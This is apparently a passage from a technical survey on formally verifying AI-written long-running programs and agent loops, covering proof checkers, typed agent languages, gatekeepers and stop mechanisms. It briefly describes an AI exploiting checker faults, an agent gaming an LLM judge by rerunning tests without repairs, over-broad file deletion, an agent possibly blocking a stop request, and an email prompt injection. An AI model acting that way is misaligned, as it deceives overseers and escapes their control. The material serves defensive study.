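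Models can help find some of these mistakes. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a file from Atmosphere with ten unproved lemmas. The model proved them all in 12 minutes for $11, after changing the statements of five, and experts agreed with all five changes. According to one lemma, if you remove the first element of a sequence, the rest never contains that element. This is false for the sequence 1, 1, so the model added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates.

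The model began to treat that lemma as suspect after Verus had repeatedly rejected its proofs. When a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds, so no rejection signals the problem. For instance, a model could easily verify the constant server if the specification required only a reply to every request.

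## Whether a gatekeeper can admit AI-written programs that run forever

Suppose an AI system submits a server with a proof that it meets its specification, and a gatekeeper accepts both. People could then run the server without trusting the AI system, provided that five things are true:

1. The checker is small and reliable enough to trust.
2. Useful long-running programs can pass it.
3. The properties it certifies matter for safety.
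4. The running program behaves like the program that the checker examined.
5. Nothing important happens in parts that the checker didn't examine.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, defend an ambitious form of this argument. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems write the programs and proofs but not the checker. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Eventually, powerful hardware would run only programs that come with proofs.

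### Trusting the checker

Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it takes enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. They conclude that even the most powerful AI system couldn't fake safety by proving a false theorem.

This is true only if the checker has no faults. Metamath's checker can be so small partly because Metamath proofs aren't programs, so it needs no termination or productivity check. Rocq's termination check alone is about 1,000 lines. The three faults fixed in Lean in September 2026 show that even a widely used proof assistant can accept a false proof. People who write ordinary proofs rarely run into such faults, but they matter more when the author is an AI system, because training that rewards a system for getting programs accepted also rewards it for exploiting a fault.

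A gatekeeper can reduce the risk by running a second, independently written checker, although nanoda caught only one of the two exploits described earlier. The gatekeeper can also accept only terminating step functions, so its safety doesn't depend on a guardedness check for corecursion.

### Which programs can pass

The counting server passes the gatekeeper easily, either as codata or as a step function. Larger systems can pass too by running terminating steps inside a trusted loop, as IronFleet and Anvil do. Most servers will need little proof if the gatekeeper requires only productivity, but if it also requires correct replies, an AI author needs the proof skills described in the previous section.

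Tegmark and Omohundro argue that society should insist on proofs of safety. They reason that a computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it that a powerful AI system may find. Listing every reachable state of a finite machine does prove any true safety property, but even for two 32-bit counters that list is far too long to go through. A safe program may therefore have no proof short enough to write down, so a rejection doesn't show that the program is dangerous.

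### Checks while the model writes

A language model writes a program in small pieces of text called tokens. In constrained decoding, a monitor tests whether the text so far can still become an acceptable program. If it can't, the model has to choose a different token. This can save the model many rejected attempts.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses coinduction for the test. In its introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the monitor forbids a plus sign because that would end the second number at 2, which is even. It allows another 2 because the model could go on to write 1+221.

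The monitor has to handle infinitely many possible completions. The set of all sums, for example, contains every number and every sum formed by adding a number to a member of the set. This definition refers to itself, so ChopChop stores it as a loop in memory. Corecursive functions called pruners then remove the unacceptable programs. When a pruner returns to a part of the set it has already processed, ChopChop closes the loop instead of continuing forever. The monitor accepts the token if any program remains. No algorithm can perform this test exactly for every property, so pruners may approximate. Nagy and colleagues used the method to enforce type safety in a subset of TypeScript.

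Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, argue that codata suit such a test poorly if the property depends on the program's data. Recording whether a variable might be zero, for example, could require a separate symbol for each possible value. Their system instead uses least fixed points and an external solver. It can stop a model from writing C code that divides by a number that might be zero. If the solver can't decide, the system either rejects the token, which may exclude a good program, or lets the model continue and checks the code later.

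Neither system checks productivity. The guardedness check would be a natural addition, because it works through a definition from the outside in, and an unguarded self-reference stays unguarded whatever the model writes next. But constrained decoding requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, so a gatekeeper that receives a finished program from a stranger still has to check it.

### What the certificate covers

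A productivity check admits a server that deletes files, as long as each response arrives in finite time. The type of an interaction tree is more useful to a gatekeeper because it lists the requests that a program can make. If the list has no request for deleting files, no program of that type can ask the runtime to delete one.

A program can also misuse a request that it is allowed to make. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer describes an agent that summarises a user's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the summary to an outsider. Meijer proposes having the model write a complete plan, in a restricted format, before it reads any email, so that text in an email can't add a step to the plan. A malicious instruction could still enter the plan through the user's request or a tool's description, so a checker looks for any path by which fetched mail could reach an external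 address. The plan runs only if no such path exists.

The policy has to be complete. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and it deletes every text file. This satisfies a specification that requires only that the two files no longer exist, so the specification also needs a frame condition, which requires every other file to remain. The delete tool's contract needs a similar condition, because otherwise a checker couldn't prove that deleting foo.txt leaves the other files alone.

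Specifications for programs that run forever can have gaps too. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) defines a coinductive safety property, in Rocq, for interaction trees that represent AI programs. The program may perform input or output only while a flag is true, and a governance check sets that flag to true. But the check sets the flag whether its answer is yes or no, and nothing sets it back to false. A program that asks once, is refused and then performs any number of actions therefore satisfies the definition. The silent loop, which performs no actions, also satisfies it.

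The check is safer where the program can't skip it. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026) puts it in a wrapper around the component that carries out the program's requests. The paper also proves that controls on the content a model produces don't guarantee that its actions are safe.

The agent incidents disclosed in 2026 involved harmful actions, and a productivity check doesn't test whether actions are harmful. A program that breaks into one computer after another is productive as long as it always reaches its next action.

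### From the checked program to the running one

A proof about a program's source code doesn't rule out faults in the compiler or runtime. The verified chain from Lustre to assembly is a good example of how to extend a proof to the compiled code, but even its theorem doesn't cover timing. Meijer expects some checks to remain at run time, as in Java, where static verification doesn't establish that every array index is in range. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that provably enforces its rules and detects tampering, but they list how to build it among the unsolved problems.

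A simpler remedy for frozen programs is a watchdog, a separate program that restarts a server if it hasn't replied within, say, one second. It needs no proof, and it also helps if the machine itself fails. But it can't fix the altered counting server, which freezes on its fourth request. Restoring the saved count of 3 makes the server freeze again on the next request, and restarting the count from zero makes its replies wrong.

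### An agent that calls a language model

An AI agent is usually a loop around a language model. At each turn, the loop sends the model the history of the conversation, receives some text, carries out the action that the text names and adds the result to the history. Write h for the history, a for the model's answer and o for the result of the action. As an interaction tree, the loop is

agent(h) = Vis(Ask(h), a ↦ Vis(Do(choose(a)), o ↦ agent(h·a·o))).

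Here `choose` is a terminating function that turns the model's text into one of the permitted actions, or into "do nothing" if the text doesn't name one. The guardedness check accepts the definition because the self-reference is inside the continuations of two requests.

The check guarantees that the loop always reaches its next request, and the types guarantee that it carries out only permitted actions. If the permitted actions are reading a message, searching the calendar and showing the user a draft, then no answer from the model, however strange, can make the loop send an email. But if they include "run a shell command", the loop can do almost anything the machine allows.

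The check doesn't cover the model's answers. The model might misread a message or request the same calendar search at every turn. The loop would still be productive, because each search is a visible request, but the user would never get a draft. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop and attributes it to the lack of an effective limit on the path that feeds results back to the model. It notes that popular agent frameworks already offer such limits.

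Another problem is that the guardedness check accepts the loop even though the history grows at every turn, like the log server's log, and will eventually be longer than the model can read.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an AI system nobody understands could supply a proof with each action it recommends. In the loop above, `choose` could return an action only if the model's answer included a valid proof that the action satisfied a policy. Checking a proof terminates, so the loop would remain productive. The guarantee would then cover the details of an action, such as the recipient of an email, as well as its kind, if somebody could state the policy formally.

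### Code written during the run

Some agents write and run new programs. Checking the loop in advance doesn't cover these programs, so the gatekeeper has to check each one before it runs.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds this into a typed language by adding an operation that takes a prompt and the definitions the model may use, and returns either a result of a chosen type t or nothing. The model must supply a program of type t, which may itself request more programs from the model. Each level of nesting lowers a depth limit, and the operation returns nothing when the limit reaches zero. As a result, the extended language keeps every guarantee of the original type system.

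The diagonal argument from the first section shows that no function in a total language can run every program that the language's own checker accepts, so the loop has to pass new programs to the runtime to be run. The type t also has to be a type of finite results. If the model supplied a server and the loop waited for it to finish, the loop would wait forever, even though both programs had passed the check.

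### Limiting every loop

A gatekeeper could also refuse endless loops and give each agent a fixed number of rounds. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, defines a small typed language for agents on this principle. Its only form of recursion is a loop with a limit n:

fix₀(e)(v) = v

fixₙ(e)(v) = e(fixₙ₋₁(e))(v).

The body e receives the current value v and a reference to the remaining loop, which has one fewer round. A typical body queries the model for an action, carries it out and continues with the remaining loop, unless the model's response is to finish. When no rounds remain, the loop returns its current value.

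Liu proves that such a loop ends within n rounds if every call to a model or a tool returns. A 1,519-line Coq proof covers the core of the theory and models these calls as functions that always return a result. Liu acknowledges that real services can time out.

The limit also bounds the cost. In Liu's example, an agent limited to 20 rounds, at $0.01 per model call, can cost at most $0.20. This assumes one call per round, but Liu's tests also allow a tool call in each round, for a maximum of 40 calls. The agent in the test made 15. The bound of n rounds holds only if the body continues the loop at most once per round. Agent loops normally meet this condition, but the types allow a body that continues the loop twice per round, which could take up to 2ⁿ − 1 rounds, or over a million for n = 20.

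Liu also tested 835 agent configurations from GitHub. The tool reported errors in 94.1% of them, but many of the parts it reported missing could have been in accompanying Python code. When Liu checked 50 of the errors by hand, 27 were real. A more informative figure is 88, the number of configurations with neither a way for the model to finish nor any other visible way of stopping.

The next table compares an endless productive loop with a loop limited to 20 rounds.

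| What might go wrong | Endless productive loop | Loop limited to 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own code freezes | excluded | excluded |
| The model asks for the same search forever | allowed | ends after 20 rounds |
| The model never answers | assumed not to happen | assumed not to happen |
| The model chooses a permitted but harmful action | allowed | allowed |

But the limit makes the agent useless for watching a mailbox for months. One solution is to put the limited loop inside an endless one. For each new message, the agent may call the model up to 20 times and must then report to the user, even if only to say it hasn't finished. This fits the type νX.μY from the section on interactive programs, with model calls in place of reads and reports in place of writes. The countdown from 20 proves that the inner loop ends. As long as each call returns, every message leads to a report,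 and the agent can run forever.

### Assuming that each model step succeeds

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the dependencies between an agent's steps as well as the shape of its loop. It represents the agent's work as a graph of steps, each with preconditions and postconditions. A step that repairs a program might have a description of the fault as its precondition and a repaired file as its postcondition. Lean verifies that earlier steps establish the preconditions of later ones.

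The verification assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can carry out the step in a way that establishes its postconditions. The formal version of this assumption, called LLMExec, requires only that such an outcome be possible. A workflow that passes therefore has steps that fit together, but any particular run may still fail.

The check is useful for finding badly designed workflows. For each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used five language models to test three workflows that passed the check and three that failed. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58% on average and the failing ones 43%. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. But the passing workflows still left 42% of the programming problems unsolved, so the assumption often fails in practice.

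A language model also writes the conditions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors, mostly conditions that were too weak. Correcting them changed no verdict. After a run, another check compares what happened with the postconditions. Lean or an ordinary program can decide most conditions, but 158 of the 1,460 needed a language model as judge.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, use such judgements to train agents that don't follow a fixed workflow. They warn that an agent may learn to fool the judge. If a condition requires repeated attempts at a repair, for instance, the agent can run the same test command several times without repairing anything. So they added fixed rules that penalise common tricks of this kind. A gatekeeper that uses a language model has the same weakness, which a proof checker is meant to avoid.

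### Stopping an agent

People may need to stop an agent at any time, but a program of type Server can never finish, because each reply must come with another server. The runtime can still stop it by sending no more requests, or the operator can switch off the machine, but the server then has no chance to save its data. A specification that requires replies forever would also count a proper shutdown as a violation.

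The type can include stopping as a third observation:

Agent = (Event → Action × Agent) × Final.

An agent now responds to each event with an action and another agent, as before. It must also be able to produce a final value, after which nothing remains to run. For the counting server, the final value can be the count so far:

stop(count(n)) = n.

A checker for copatterns rejects a definition that leaves out an observation, so every accepted agent has an equation for the stop observation. The agent that remains after each event has the same type, so it can be stopped too. Stopping an agent returns a final value, which is data, and computing it terminates. Liveness requirements can be changed so that the agent has to keep replying only until someone stops it.

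Making "stop" an ordinary event would be weaker, because an agent could respond to it and then continue. Liu's language covers the cases where the model finishes or the rounds run out, but it has no construct for a stop request from outside.

This resolves the conflict in theory, but practical problems remain. The runtime can use stop only between steps, so an agent in the middle of a very long computation must finish it first or be interrupted by force. The final value should contain only data to save, because a list of last actions could include starting another copy of the agent. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as scheduling a job on another machine. Finally, somebody has to send the stop request, and an agent with access to the runtime's machine might block it.

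### Restricted languages and proofs about ordinary code

Many programmers would object that none of this requires a special language, since one can write a server in C or Rust and prove that it behaves correctly. If the proof covers the server's full behaviour, showing that it never freezes is a small part of the work, so a language that guarantees this part saves little effort.

A proof assistant has to be total for its proofs to be trusted, but the programs those proofs describe don't have to be. The message server that Koh and colleagues verified was written in C, and Anvil's controllers are written in Rust. Nowak and Rusu proved their two Collatz programs equivalent without using Rocq's productivity checker, and such equivalences carry over to any implementation that handles the programs' requests faithfully.

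The evidence is weaker for the requirement that a server keep responding. The proof about the C server holds even if the server stops at any point. IronFleet and Anvil proved liveness, but both used terminating steps inside a simple loop, which is close to the restriction that is unnecessary according to the objection. A restricted language also gives its guarantee without any proof from the program's author, which matters if nobody has written a full specification.

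Tegmark and Omohundro would accept any kind of program that comes with a proof, but they expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify easily. That would exclude the agent loop above, because its model is a neural network. Meijer keeps the model and restricts the plans it writes. This suits requests the agent can plan in advance, but an agent that decides its next step from what it has just read needs a new plan and a new check each time. Meijer notes that nobody has formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's performance, though he expects it to help.

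A restricted language takes less work than an ordinary one if the gatekeeper must guarantee that an agent keeps responding, uses only listed actions and can always stop, because a type such as Agent states most of this in one line that the user can read. If the gatekeeper must guarantee that the agent's replies are correct, somebody has to write a specification and a proof in either language. If AI systems become reliable at writing the proofs, using an ordinary language will take less extra work, but people will still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.
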